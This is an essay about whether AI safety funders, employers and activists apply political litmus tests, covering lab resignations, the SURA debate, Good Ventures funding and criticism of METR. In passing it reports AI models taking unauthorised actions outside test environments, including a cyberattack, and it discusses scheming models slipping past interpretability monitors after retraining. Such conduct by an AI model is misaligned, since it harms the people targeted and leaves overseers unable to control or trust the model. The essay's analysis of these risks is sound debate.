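Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

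Two of his senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of this but stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to align a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

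A funder or recruiter who assumed that anyone working at Anthropic was complacent would therefore be wrong about Hubinger and Marks. They disagree with Coxon about what a worried person should do.

The blogger Scott Alexander took up that question a few weeks later in a LessWrong post called *Against SURA*. The letters stand for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", his name for a group of ideas he thought were becoming too popular. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition. By Alexander's account, supporters of SURA believe that:

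- a company that takes alignment seriously must stop building, even if its rivals will carry on;
- employees who take alignment seriously should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors;
- a country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries keep racing.

Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts that it will happen. He thinks much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C, in which the careful companies stay ahead of the careless ones, pause among themselves when AI is about to become dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. Plan C only works if the leading companies employ people who understand the danger. Persuading those people to quit makes a global pause slightly more likely, at best, and makes Plan C much worse.

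He thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of these claims: that alignment is close to hopeless under Plan C, that racing is wrong regardless of its results, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help raise the alarm.

Mowshowitz agrees that people may have to rely on Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks resignations conflict less with preparing for Plan C than Alexander supposes. In his view, if every worried person quit, that might well damage Plan C, but a few more resignations than now could help both plans. He also thinks resignations obviously work as warnings.

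Coxon's own resignation supports his argument, since the chief executives called for a slowdown within days. But it is only one case, and he resigned at a favourable time. Nolan reports that models at both companies had recently taken unauthorised actions outside their test environments, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, so people were already alarmed.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, objected that Alexander had picked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops work on capabilities, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts training again if no other company follows. Under that plan, the worried employees would stay at the company. The plan addresses much of Alexander's objection to companies pausing alone, but it doesn't cover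 what an employee should do if her company refuses to pause.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes an exchange in which Alexander defended himself again. He thinks war is evil, but he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace offered a different comparison, in which drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. If the government stopped the cartels, Pace asked, should it reward the citizens or arrest them too?

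Pace's comparison is better in one respect, because every frontier lab adds to the danger it warns about, while Ukraine's army did not create the danger it fights. But Pace imagines a government that can arrest both militias, and Alexander asks what to do while no government will do that.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the broader objection that a moral rule should still give good results when everyone follows it. Plan C fails that requirement because any company or country can tell itself that it is the responsible one and so must get ahead. Alexander could reply that some companies really are more careful than others, but each company would have to judge fairly whether it is one of them.

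### When a job becomes a test

These are arguments about strategy, and Alexander's critics answered him at length instead of excluding him. The disagreement would become a litmus test if people who control jobs, training or grants started turning lab employees away. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one commenter wanted MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, to refuse all mentors from OpenAI. There is no sign that MATS agreed.

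In the clearest decision on record, one of AI safety's main recruiters chose to keep advertising jobs at AI labs, which is evidence that the field doesn't shun lab employees. The recruiter, 80,000 Hours, gives career advice to people who want to do good. In 2023 a critic asked it to change how it advertised jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. It removed one engineering post that seemed to be mostly about capabilities and kept the others. It answered that a lab could be the best next step for some of its readers, even in a role that had nothing to do with safety.

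An older post, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, urged readers to quit. One reader, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 50%, gave a common reply. They expected most replacements for those who quit to be almost as skilled but to care far less about the risk.

If that reader is right about replacements, a campaign to quit would also change what outsiders can infer from a job at a lab. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 alignment researchers think AI could well kill everyone. If 20 of them resign and the company replaces them with people who are not worried, an outsider who assumes that its alignment researchers are unconcerned would be wrong about 20 of them instead of 40. Loury described the same process for forbidden remarks, in which suspicion becomes more accurate because people act on it.

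### The Mechanize dispute

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts AI progress, to start a company called Mechanize. They planned to build simulated workplaces and training data that would let AI automate the whole economy. Epoch had received money from the funder Open Philanthropy, and many people thought of it as a safety organisation. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI, called Barnett a "sellout and traitor".

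Critics also objected to the founders' conduct, saying they had taken money that donors gave for safety and were using the results to work against it. Barnett replied that the company had separate funding and did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. A critic correctly pointed out that "meaningfully" was vague enough to allow some use, but nobody produced evidence that the founders had misused anything.

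The other accusation was that speeding up AI is harmful, whoever does it. Barnett had argued publicly against slowing AI down for more than two years, so he had not betrayed a position he once held. Several participants thought the people accusing him of betrayal were really angry about which side he was on. One compared him with the former OpenAI employees who warned the public about the company. Those employees also used what they had learned at work against their employer's interests, and AI safety people mostly admire them for it. Someone who condemns Barnett but praises them needs a reason other than loyalty to an employer.

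Critics concluded that forecasting groups should be more careful about whom they hire, because if a group's staff leave to speed up AI, donors who fear AI will give it less and researchers elsewhere may stop sharing information with it. An Epoch employee answered that hiring this way was "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". Erdil, for example, thought human-level AI was decades away. A group that had hired only people who expected it within a few years would have had nobody to argue for his view.

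Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said that he had grown more sceptical about AI risk as he learned more, and that his staff held a range of views. He also noted that the *AI 2027* scenario relied heavily on Epoch's work. This is a strong argument against hiring for shared views, because some of the field's most alarmed forecasters were using data from people who did not share their alarm.

The departures and angry posts are public, but there is no public record of a safety group refusing to hire someone because of them. If hiring has become stricter, concern about confidential information would explain it just as well as a desire for staff who agree. A confidentiality agreement would address that concern without excluding sceptics, while a question about beliefs would have excluded Barnett, whose opinions were never secret.

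### Newcomers who feel shut out

Transformer published an article arguing that AI safety needs more ordinary people. In the comments, an anonymous reader who had joined the field as an outsider wrote that those who did not subscribe to "the doom thinking" were "made to feel crazy or ostracized". Another reader agreed, writing that outsiders take the courses, volunteer and finally get hired, only to find a culture that treats them as intellectually inferior.

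This testimony comes from two anonymous people, and neither mentioned a pause. The expected belief seems to have been about how dangerous AI is, which is closer to the field's purpose than a position on policy is. The second reader's complaint may also be about status, because a technical group that looks down on people without technical training will make them miserable whatever they think about extinction.

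Some people defend a degree of exclusiveness for other reasons. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that there was a "huge epistemic gap" between the small community of insiders and everyone else. He worries that a mass movement would take up so many causes that it dropped extinction, and that it would waste experts' credibility. Someone could hold this view without caring whether a recruit supported a pause. But an organisation could also cite it as a respectable reason to reject anyone who seems not to fit, which can hide a litmus test.

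The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement and dismissed him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of a podcast in which he said that people ought to respond to the AI race by burning down the labs. Sherman regretted the wording. The centre was reacting to language that might encourage violence, not to a policy position, and it later campaigned against Anthropic.

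### How concentrated the money is

Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has long been the field's largest donor. It mostly follows the advice of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In late 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong's parent organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, estimated that about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures.

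Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, said in *lukeprog's quick takes* that the figure was wrong, particularly for his own team, and pointed to a large project that others had mostly paid for. Habryka replied that Good Ventures gave away about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. He credited Open Philanthropy with about $10 million a year of other people's money from the project, so by his estimate it would take three projects of that size to bring the share below 95%.

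Habryka conceded that he knew less about AI policy, where the share could be much lower. The $600 million covers every cause, including global health, so his 95% does not measure how much of AI safety depends on Good Ventures. Muehlhauser had access to the figures but did not give any.

The main donor's share of a field's funding determines whether other donors can replace the money when it drops a subject. Suppose that a field receives $100 million a year, and its main donor drops a subject that took 2% of that donor's budget. If the donor supplied $60 million, the subject loses $1.2 million, which the other donors could replace with 3% of their $40 million. If the donor supplied $95 million, the subject loses $1.9 million, and the others would have to spend 38% of their $5 million to replace it, so the donor's decision is close to a ban on the subject.

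### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024 the foundation announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that it was leaving several smaller causes and did not plan to enter new ones soon. Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees for the unpleasant surprise. It said its staff had wanted to explore, for example, whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally (research on "digital minds"), but Good Ventures would not fund this work. A reader of the update said the other dropped causes he knew of were gene editing, wild animal welfare and the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

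These decisions are on record, and in the one about digital minds, the funder ruled out a subject without judging any particular proposal. But none of those subjects is a policy position. An exclusion that emerged later was the closest thing to a political test. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy".

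He thought this should make little difference to anyone's plans. The boundaries were unclear, many of the foundation's grantees worked with Republicans, and his team regularly recommended conservative projects to other donors. Millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available, but after years of searching the team had found only a few projects it considered good enough.

Habryka believed that some people could do such work, but that Muehlhauser's team seldom met them and the foundation's attitude discouraged them from starting. The same puzzle arises with conservatives in American universities. There would be a shortage of good applicants if few conservatives cared about AI risk, but also if conservatives had heard that the main donor did not want them.

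People have looked for evidence of a political test in past grants, and one reader asked an AI model about all the 2024 grants, but these efforts had little success. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, the example given of right-of-centre work that Open Philanthropy had supported was a Norwegian think tank that promotes foreign aid, which is weak evidence about American politics. A list of grants cannot reveal a test because it leaves out failed applications and people who never applied.

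Lightcone also lost its funding, according to a comment in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*. Habryka blamed the donor's concern for appearances. His main claim, as summarised in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), is that Moskovitz began to worry more about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this tightly constrained Open Philanthropy. The podcast's hosts warned listeners that it was one-sided. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it sent a written response instead.

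Moskovitz had given his own reasons in the discussion of the 2024 announcement. He said that grants used up his attention and reputation as well as his money, and that he did not want to answer for work he did not believe in. Even one of the people who pressed Muehlhauser for details thought it unfair to criticise donors for declining to fund work that conflicts with their values, and asked only that such an important funder say openly what it would not support. Other donors could then step in, and nobody would build a career expecting funding that would not come.

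Habryka also guessed that criticising Good Ventures in public made a grant less likely. Muehlhauser posted a list of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees who had criticised frontier AI companies, though it included two journalists by mistake. The list is good evidence that grantees could criticise the companies, but it doesn't show whether criticising Good Ventures hurt their chances of a grant.

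Good Ventures has since partly changed its position, becoming willing to fund research on digital minds again and to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. It may have become less cautious, or the work may have seemed more valuable once Republicans controlled Washington and more people took the interests of AI systems seriously. When Coefficient Giving adopted its new name, it also planned to advise more donors, which would make the field less dependent on one couple's preferences.

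### Money tied to Anthropic

Much of the new money could come from Anthropic's shareholders. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who has long funded AI safety, led the company's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

The sums are very large by the field's standards. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was aiming for a stock market value of almost $2 trillion. At that value, a 1% stake would be worth $20 billion. Donating 80% of that stake would provide $16 billion, enough to match Good Ventures' $600 million a year for more than 26 years. Only part of the money would go to AI safety, but even a small part would change who funds the field.

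A researcher who hopes for some of this money has a reason to be polite about Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks says that some groups did not sign the MisAnthropic Statement partly because they feared losing funding. Hendrycks is an interested party, however, and so far no known grant decision shows an Anthropic shareholder punishing a critic.

Anthropic's shareholders do not all want the same policies. Tallinn signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause two years after he invested. Donors who believe that a careful company can build AI safely will also tend to fund researchers who already agree, so agreement between donors and grantees does not show that funding changed anyone's views. The study of nuclear think tanks had the same problem because it looked at funding at only one point in time. The problem is easier to avoid in AI safety because most donors who hold Anthropic shares have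 yet to give most of their money. Someone could record what their future grantees say about the company now and compare it with what they say in five years.

### The American government's vocabulary

Governments can also make funding and access depend on the terms researchers use. In March 2025, Wired reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had sent a new agreement to the outside researchers who worked with its AI Safety Institute. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and had added a request that they prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

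The wording is a documented decision, which makes it stronger evidence than most claims about private funders. Its effects are less clear. A new administration is entitled to change what it wants from research partners, and Wired did not report that officials had asked anyone for their views on AI regulation or expelled anyone over them. One researcher who criticised the change spoke anonymously for fear of reprisals.

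In June 2025 the government renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but some of the work continued. That September the center published tests of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, including how easily an attacker could hijack them, which many people would call safety research. A researcher who studies cyberattacks can describe her work as security and lose very little, but that is harder to do for a study of whether a hiring program treats women unfairly.

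The two pressures favoured opposite positions, but a group could still suffer from both. In early 2025, a conservative organisation worried about extinction from AI might have struggled to win support from the field's biggest donor because of its politics, and from the Republican government because of its vocabulary.

### Does safety research give cover for racing?

Some critics think that technical safety work at the labs does harm even when the researchers are sincere, for example by giving the companies good publicity. In 2023 Ngo quoted a critic who said there was no rigorous basis for thinking that interpretability would help in the long term, but plenty of opportunity for companies to advertise its "hypothetical big breakthroughs". Ngo saw this as a central example of his fear that people would oppose some of the most productive research because they had decided that the problem was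 close to impossible.

The other version is that a chatbot which threatens its users is hard to sell, so a researcher who fixes it helps the company grow. In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter argued that the improvements between Sydney, Microsoft's erratic chatbot of early 2023, and the finished GPT-4 were superficial. He thought commercial progress would have stopped if alignment researchers had refused to make them.

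Someone answered that the companies would have found less scrupulous people to do the same job. The first commenter cited xAI, saying it had few researchers who thought about long-term alignment and suffered for it when its chatbot began calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025. The other replied that xAI had few customers anyway, because it was neither first nor best, and that businesses mainly pay for help with coding. xAI differs from its rivals in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. The claim that progress would have halted is the weakest part of the argument, but some safety work plausibly makes products easier to sell.

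The argument applies best to training that removes a visible fault but may leave its cause in place. It hardly applies to keeping secure records of what models do or letting outsiders inspect the models, which participants on both sides of the discussion considered fairly safe choices.

Interpretability falls in between. One participant described a company whose tools suggest that a model is scheming. The company tries ten kinds of extra training, and the tools no longer flag two of the resulting models. Those two may be honest, or they may have the same fault in a form that the tools miss. If every retrained model were still faulty and each had a 15% chance of slipping past the check, the chance that at least one of the ten would pass is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. The research in this example is sound, but the company misuses it by retraining until a model passes.

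A member of OpenAI's alignment team objected to this line of thought. He distrusts any argument for making things worse now so that they will be better later, because he thinks people usually succeed only in making things worse. He also said that safety staff at OpenAI did not feel powerless, though he didn't expect outsiders to take his word for it. One reply was that a researcher can decline to shield a reckless company from the consequences of its choices without wanting anyone to be harmed. That distinction is fair in principle, but in practice users would suffer the consequences along with the company.

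PauseAI's leaders have said that they cautiously support some technical safety research. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum called even that position "insane", because so many AI researchers already work on capabilities without considering the risks. A defender replied that she supported many kinds of alignment research and expected the benefits of interpretability to outweigh its downsides. She objected to work that is called alignment research but mostly speeds up AI, such as automating AI research. They mostly disagreed about which projects count as alignment research, which a funder could decide project by project.

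There is little evidence that the argument has moved anyone out of interpretability or oversight research. McAleese estimates that technical work doubled in three years, and Silva and Oduro found that safety's share of conference papers grew more than tenfold between 2020 and 2025. Neither count tracked individual researchers or their reasons for choosing their subjects, so a small movement away from interpretability could go unnoticed amid the growth.

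The best-documented retreat from an interpretability method had technical causes. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders, a popular way of breaking a model's internal activity into pieces that people can understand. The team had used them to detect harmful intentions in users' requests, and a much simpler method worked better. A later drop in the number of papers on sparse autoencoders would therefore not show that campaigners had driven researchers away.

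Some researchers have changed employers but continued to study the same subject. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic for the outside evaluator METR. If many others did the same, the quit-the-labs campaign might change who pays for safety research, and how much access researchers have to unreleased models, before it changed what they study.

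## When is a test justified, and what limits its costs?

Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has an obvious reason to care whether a colleague stays at a frontier lab. She may also feel complicit if she treats his choice as a private matter of opinion.

### The case for a test

Defenders of Tegmark's two camps argued that a shared label can hide incompatible aims. Richard Ngo has described another such division within AI safety. People who worry most about terrorists and reckless companies tend to want central control over powerful AI, while people who worry most about tyranny tend to want power over AI spread widely. A donor who gave to "AI safety" without asking questions could fund one group to restrict access to models and another to release them.

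Campaigns need agreement on what to demand. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that his group welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. This open policy test is reasonable for a campaign, but not for a funder of technical research.

A second argument is that neutrality can help whoever profits from doubt. The tobacco and fossil fuel companies that deliberately spread doubt about the science needed only to keep the debate looking even. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied American newspaper coverage of global warming between 1988 and 2002 and found that just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although most climate scientists had by then settled on human ones. A conference that insisted on one sceptic for every worried speaker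 could mislead its audience in the same way.

But the newspapers' mistake was to ignore the weight of the evidence, and they could have avoided it without asking any scientist about carbon taxes. The comparison also works only if there is a settled finding to protect. Researchers have nothing like the climate record for the claim that superintelligence would escape human control, so a rule against hearing the other side could just as easily protect an error.

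The moral argument is harder to answer. A researcher who believes that a project may kill people can't be expected to discuss it as she would a disagreement about software. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb, and few people now think that courtesy to his colleagues obliged him to stay. A researcher with this belief can refuse to work on the project, refuse to help those who do, and try to persuade them to stop.

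However, Rotblat withdrew his own labour, while a litmus test penalises other people for their opinions. The other side can use the same reasoning to justify its own test. About 60 million people die each year, and a grant-maker who thinks advanced AI would soon prevent many of those deaths could call a pause lethal and turn away everyone who supports one. If both sides act on their fears this way, the result depends on who controls the money, and neither side finds out whether it was wrong.

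### How the cost of error affects the evidence needed

The philosopher Heather Douglas offers a more precise account of how moral stakes should enter research. She builds on Richard Rudner's 1953 argument that we should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. Rudner and Douglas hold that scientists should consider the consequences of each error when deciding how much evidence to demand.

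Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let officials decide what to do. Douglas answered that scientists face such choices long before they have a probability to report. Her example, in a 2000 paper, was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides in different years disagreed about how many showed cancer. Someone had to decide how to count the borderline slides, and counting them as harmless risked underestimating a danger to the public. AI researchers make similar choices when they decide whether a model's ambiguous action counts as attempted sabotage.

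A simple rule shows how the stakes set the standard. Let *a* be the cost of trusting a monitor that does not work and *b* the cost of rejecting one that does. Trusting it makes sense if the probability that it works is above

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

Suppose Ben, who opposes a pause, thinks misplaced trust in a monitor would be 4 times as bad as misplaced doubt. He should then require an 80% probability that the monitor works before trusting it. Ana, who supports a pause, thinks misplaced trust would be 99 times as bad, so she should require 99%. This time they both start at 50%. They also agree that a working monitor passes a certain trial 95% of the time and a useless one passes 20% of the time, so each pass multiplies the odds that the monitor works by 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75.

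| Independent trials passed | Probability that it works | Ben (needs 80%) | Ana (needs 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.6% | trusts it | waits |
| 2 | 95.8% | trusts it | waits |
| 3 | 99.1% | trusts it | trusts it |

Ana and Ben disagree about what to do after the first trial, but neither is being irrational or partisan. They still interpret the trial the same way, and Ana can tell Ben in advance what would change her mind.

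Suppose Ana suspects that opponents of a pause run easy trials, which a useless monitor would pass 40% of the time. Each of Ben's passes then multiplies the odds by only 2.375, so she needs six passes instead of three. If she thinks Ben repeats the same mistake every time, six of his trials may be worth little more than one, and she should ask someone else to run a harder trial. Her distrust justifies asking for more trials or a different experimenter, but it would justify ignoring Ben altogether only if he reported a pass whatever happened. She could look for signs of that in his records without knowing his views on a pause.

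Douglas similarly argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace it. She allows them a more direct role in choosing what to study and which methods are ethical. A funder who thinks a project would speed up dangerous AI can therefore refuse to pay for it. But inductive risk does not support turning down a harmless project because its author opposes a pause.

### Lost information and lost allies

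Models of silence predict that a test will hide information, and Akash describes one way this happens in AI safety. He writes in *Akash's Shortform* that many people who enter the field hope to work for a frontier lab one day and believe that a reputation for criticising the labs would rule this out, so strong criticism comes mostly from people who have given up on such jobs. He was describing what people expect and gave no count of applicants the labs had rejected. If he is right, the labs hear least from the critics they might have hired, and the public can mistake the critics who do speak out for the only ones.

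Tests also reduce the number of allies a field has, and the loss grows with each position that members must share. Suppose 60% of the public supports a rule on AI, and a movement for that rule also expects its members to take a particular side on immigration and on housing. If half of the supporters agree with the movement on each of those issues, and their views on the two are unrelated, only 15% of the public would pass all three tests. In practice, people's political views are correlated, so the loss would be smaller, but the people who remained would mostly belong to one political party.

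One writer on LessWrong accepted that AI safety must argue about treaties, licences and control of computing power, because that is its purpose, but he wanted people in the field to stop commenting publicly on everything else. He gave the example of an invented astronomer who has found an asteroid that may hit the Earth. Between appearances to warn the public, she posts about zoning reform, and people start to wonder how real the asteroid is. He thought similar comments had helped opponents of climate policy present it as part of a left-wing package.

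Some readers disputed the history. One pointed out that almost half of the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour action on climate change, which suggests it isn't a left-wing issue everywhere. Another thought AI safety had already suffered from keeping its distance from the left, because people with a left-wing suspicion of profit would have been slower to join the labs. Neither the writer nor his critics could show how much harm unrelated political comments had done, but the advice to avoid them is easy to follow as long as it remains advice. An employer that enforced it by checking applicants' old posts about housing would be imposing a political litmus test of its own.

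### The attack on METR

Opponents can also apply a test from outside, as happened to the evaluator METR in September 2026. That month Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. On 21 September Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) warned that a partisan class of supposedly neutral experts was trying to take control of AI. The foundation, which campaigns against what it regards as government-backed censorship, described METR in the report's summary as an organisation whose chief executive had advocated "fringe ideological positions like open borders".

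A view on immigration has no bearing on whether METR measures AI models accurately, but the attack came when such associations were politically useful. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reported that several Trump administration officials had begun to denounce effective altruism, and that critics were using some members' support for open borders to discredit the whole movement. About 70% of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey, so the movement was easy to label as left-wing. The campaign may not have persuaded the public. In a recent Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began.

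The blogger SE Gyges had published a much better criticism of METR five days earlier. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no, for reasons that anyone can examine:

- METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building with some of them;
- it has too few people for the job;
- Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants.

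Gyges added that an accountant would normally have to step aside if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. METR also says AI companies have given it access and tokens (credits for running their models), which it uses in its research.

These are questions about conflicts of interest and power, and METR could address them by changing its rules or its office. It can also point to its public criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its chief executive could address the complaint over open borders only by recanting or resigning, and neither would change the quality of METR's measurements.

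The field should not rule out leaders who have a political past. Critics looking for a disqualifying opinion will usually find one, and if the field screened its leaders for such opinions, it would be excluding people on its opponents' behalf. METR is less vulnerable to such critics if outsiders can repeat its tests.

### Would a mass movement help?

The fear of losing credibility is also behind a dispute about whether AI safety should become a popular cause. In September 2025 Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that campaigners were about to make AI policy worse. His first reason was that useful policies change quickly, while movements hold on to specific demands and treat changing them as betrayal. If people had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, he wrote, its demand would already be unworkable. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed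 limits because everyone can see whether fewer people die. Leaders of an AI movement would find it hard to justify a new demand because people can't see the risk of extinction fall.

He feared that other causes would crowd out extinction because he thought the technical case for AI safety was too complicated to draw large crowds to protests. Organisers would have to recruit people through anger about jobs, the environment and big companies, and those concerns might soon set the agenda.

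Leicht's third worry was that organised support would make real support look fake. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a federal bill. Leicht thinks they did so partly because they believed the opposition came from ordinary voters. If donors had visibly paid to organise that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it. Voters would also blame researchers for whatever the most extreme protesters did. Radical activists can make moderates look reasonable only if the public can tell the two groups apart, which is difficult when both depend on the same donors.

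Movement-builders reply that the quiet approach has already been tried. As Transformer recounted, insiders helped shape President Biden's 2023 order on AI and the European Union's AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Meanwhile, a group of industry-backed political funds started with more than $100 million. Movement-builders argue that experts need voters' support because they have no comparable sum.

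Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that technical people underestimate how well the public can follow a complicated subject. She thinks the climate movement benefited from having many groups that shared a broad aim but used different tactics. Her example of a useful radical group was Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the group, and its members said they had failed, but based on its research, her organisation credits them with drawing attention to home insulation, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, pointed to the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined pressure in Parliament with popular support. That campaign took twenty years to win its first major law, which is longer than many people in AI safety think they have.

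Both sides can cite events since then. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres, and Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that the new populism about AI was not working out quite as safety advocates had hoped. That fits Leicht's warning about capture, as does Transformer's later report that many people on social media cheered an act of violence that AI insiders had condemned. On the other hand, public alarm has grown, and the heads of several AI companies have called for a slowdown. Nobody can say how much of that is due to campaigners, who were few, and how much to what AI systems did.

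Leicht is more persuasive about technical organisations, which gain little from a rally and could lose their access to officials. He is less persuasive that nobody should build a movement, because his argument assumes that existing popular support will survive without organisers while industry spends heavily on the other side. He also urges funders to dissociate clearly from movement-building. A funder that stops paying for rallies is choosing between activities, but one that also drops an interpretability researcher because she marches with PauseAI at weekends is applying a litmus test, this time against supporters of a pause.

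### Honest brokers and expert panels

One way to limit the damage is to give people different jobs. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke, who wrote about the taboo on adaptation, distinguished four roles for scientists:

- a pure scientist publishes findings and leaves their use to others;
- a science arbiter answers factual questions that officials ask;
- an issue advocate argues for a particular policy;
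- an honest broker sets out a range of policies and what each would probably do.

Pielke thinks democracy needs open advocates. He objects to people who present a policy as the only conclusion the science permits, because they hide a value judgement inside a factual claim. If a minister asked whether to pause AI, an honest broker might describe a unilateral pause, a treaty, licences for large models and no new rules, with the main uncertainties of each. A researcher could do that without saying which option she preferred.

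Someone still has to decide which options go on the list, and leaving out a permanent ban or a faster race would already be taking a position. Pielke therefore thinks committees with varied members suit the role better than individuals. His evidence is case studies and argument. One of the best-known examples is discouraging, since Congress closed the US Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 even though the office gave it options without recommending one.

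Similarly, the IPCC's rule is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain, follows the same rule. About 100 experts wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025, which summarises evidence about the capabilities and risks of AI without recommending particular policies. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, signed the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement against superintelligence, so a rule barring people with public positions from leading such a report would have excluded him. Readers can judge the report by its text, which other experts with different views had to accept.

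A promise not to prescribe policy, like the climate panel's, can become a reason to leave out facts that favour a particular policy. Governments approve the panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. In 2014 they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because these could have affected negotiations over who should cut the most. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. There is also no good way to measure whether the promise earned the panel more trust, since nobody can observe the same panel without it.

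### Conditional signatures and anonymous polls

Other remedies make it safer for people to reveal what they think. Tegmark's offer to let employees sign only if enough colleagues did so is what economists call an assurance contract. Employees no longer have to fear being alone on a list, but they may still fear a boss who dislikes everyone on it. An organiser also has to choose how many signatures to require. If she requires 100 and collects 95, publishing nothing protects those 95 people but hides how many agreed.

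The Free State Project gives some idea of how well such promises work. It asked American libertarians to pledge to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th pledge. The project reached that number in 2016, but five years later only a few thousand people had moved. The scheme should work better for open letters, because the organiser already holds the signatures. There is no public record of how many employees accepted Tegmark's offer. The method also doesn't help people who disagree with the letter's wording, as Boaz Barak did.

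An anonymous poll can include people who would not sign anything, and there is good experimental evidence that publishing the results changes behaviour. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed about 500 married men in Riyadh. Most privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but most also underestimated how many of the other men in the room agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen half the true figure. Of those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. Several months later, the wives of the men told the figure were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home.

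The result from Saudi husbands may not carry over to AI researchers, who are a very different group. The experiment worked because the men were wrong about each other's views. If AI safety researchers already know how many of their colleagues favour a pause, a poll will change little. It would at least show whether they know, if the organisers drew a sample from a list of people in the field instead of relying on volunteers. They would also need to ask under what conditions respondents would support a pause, because someone who supports a worldwide pause may oppose a national one.

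### Separating research from campaigning

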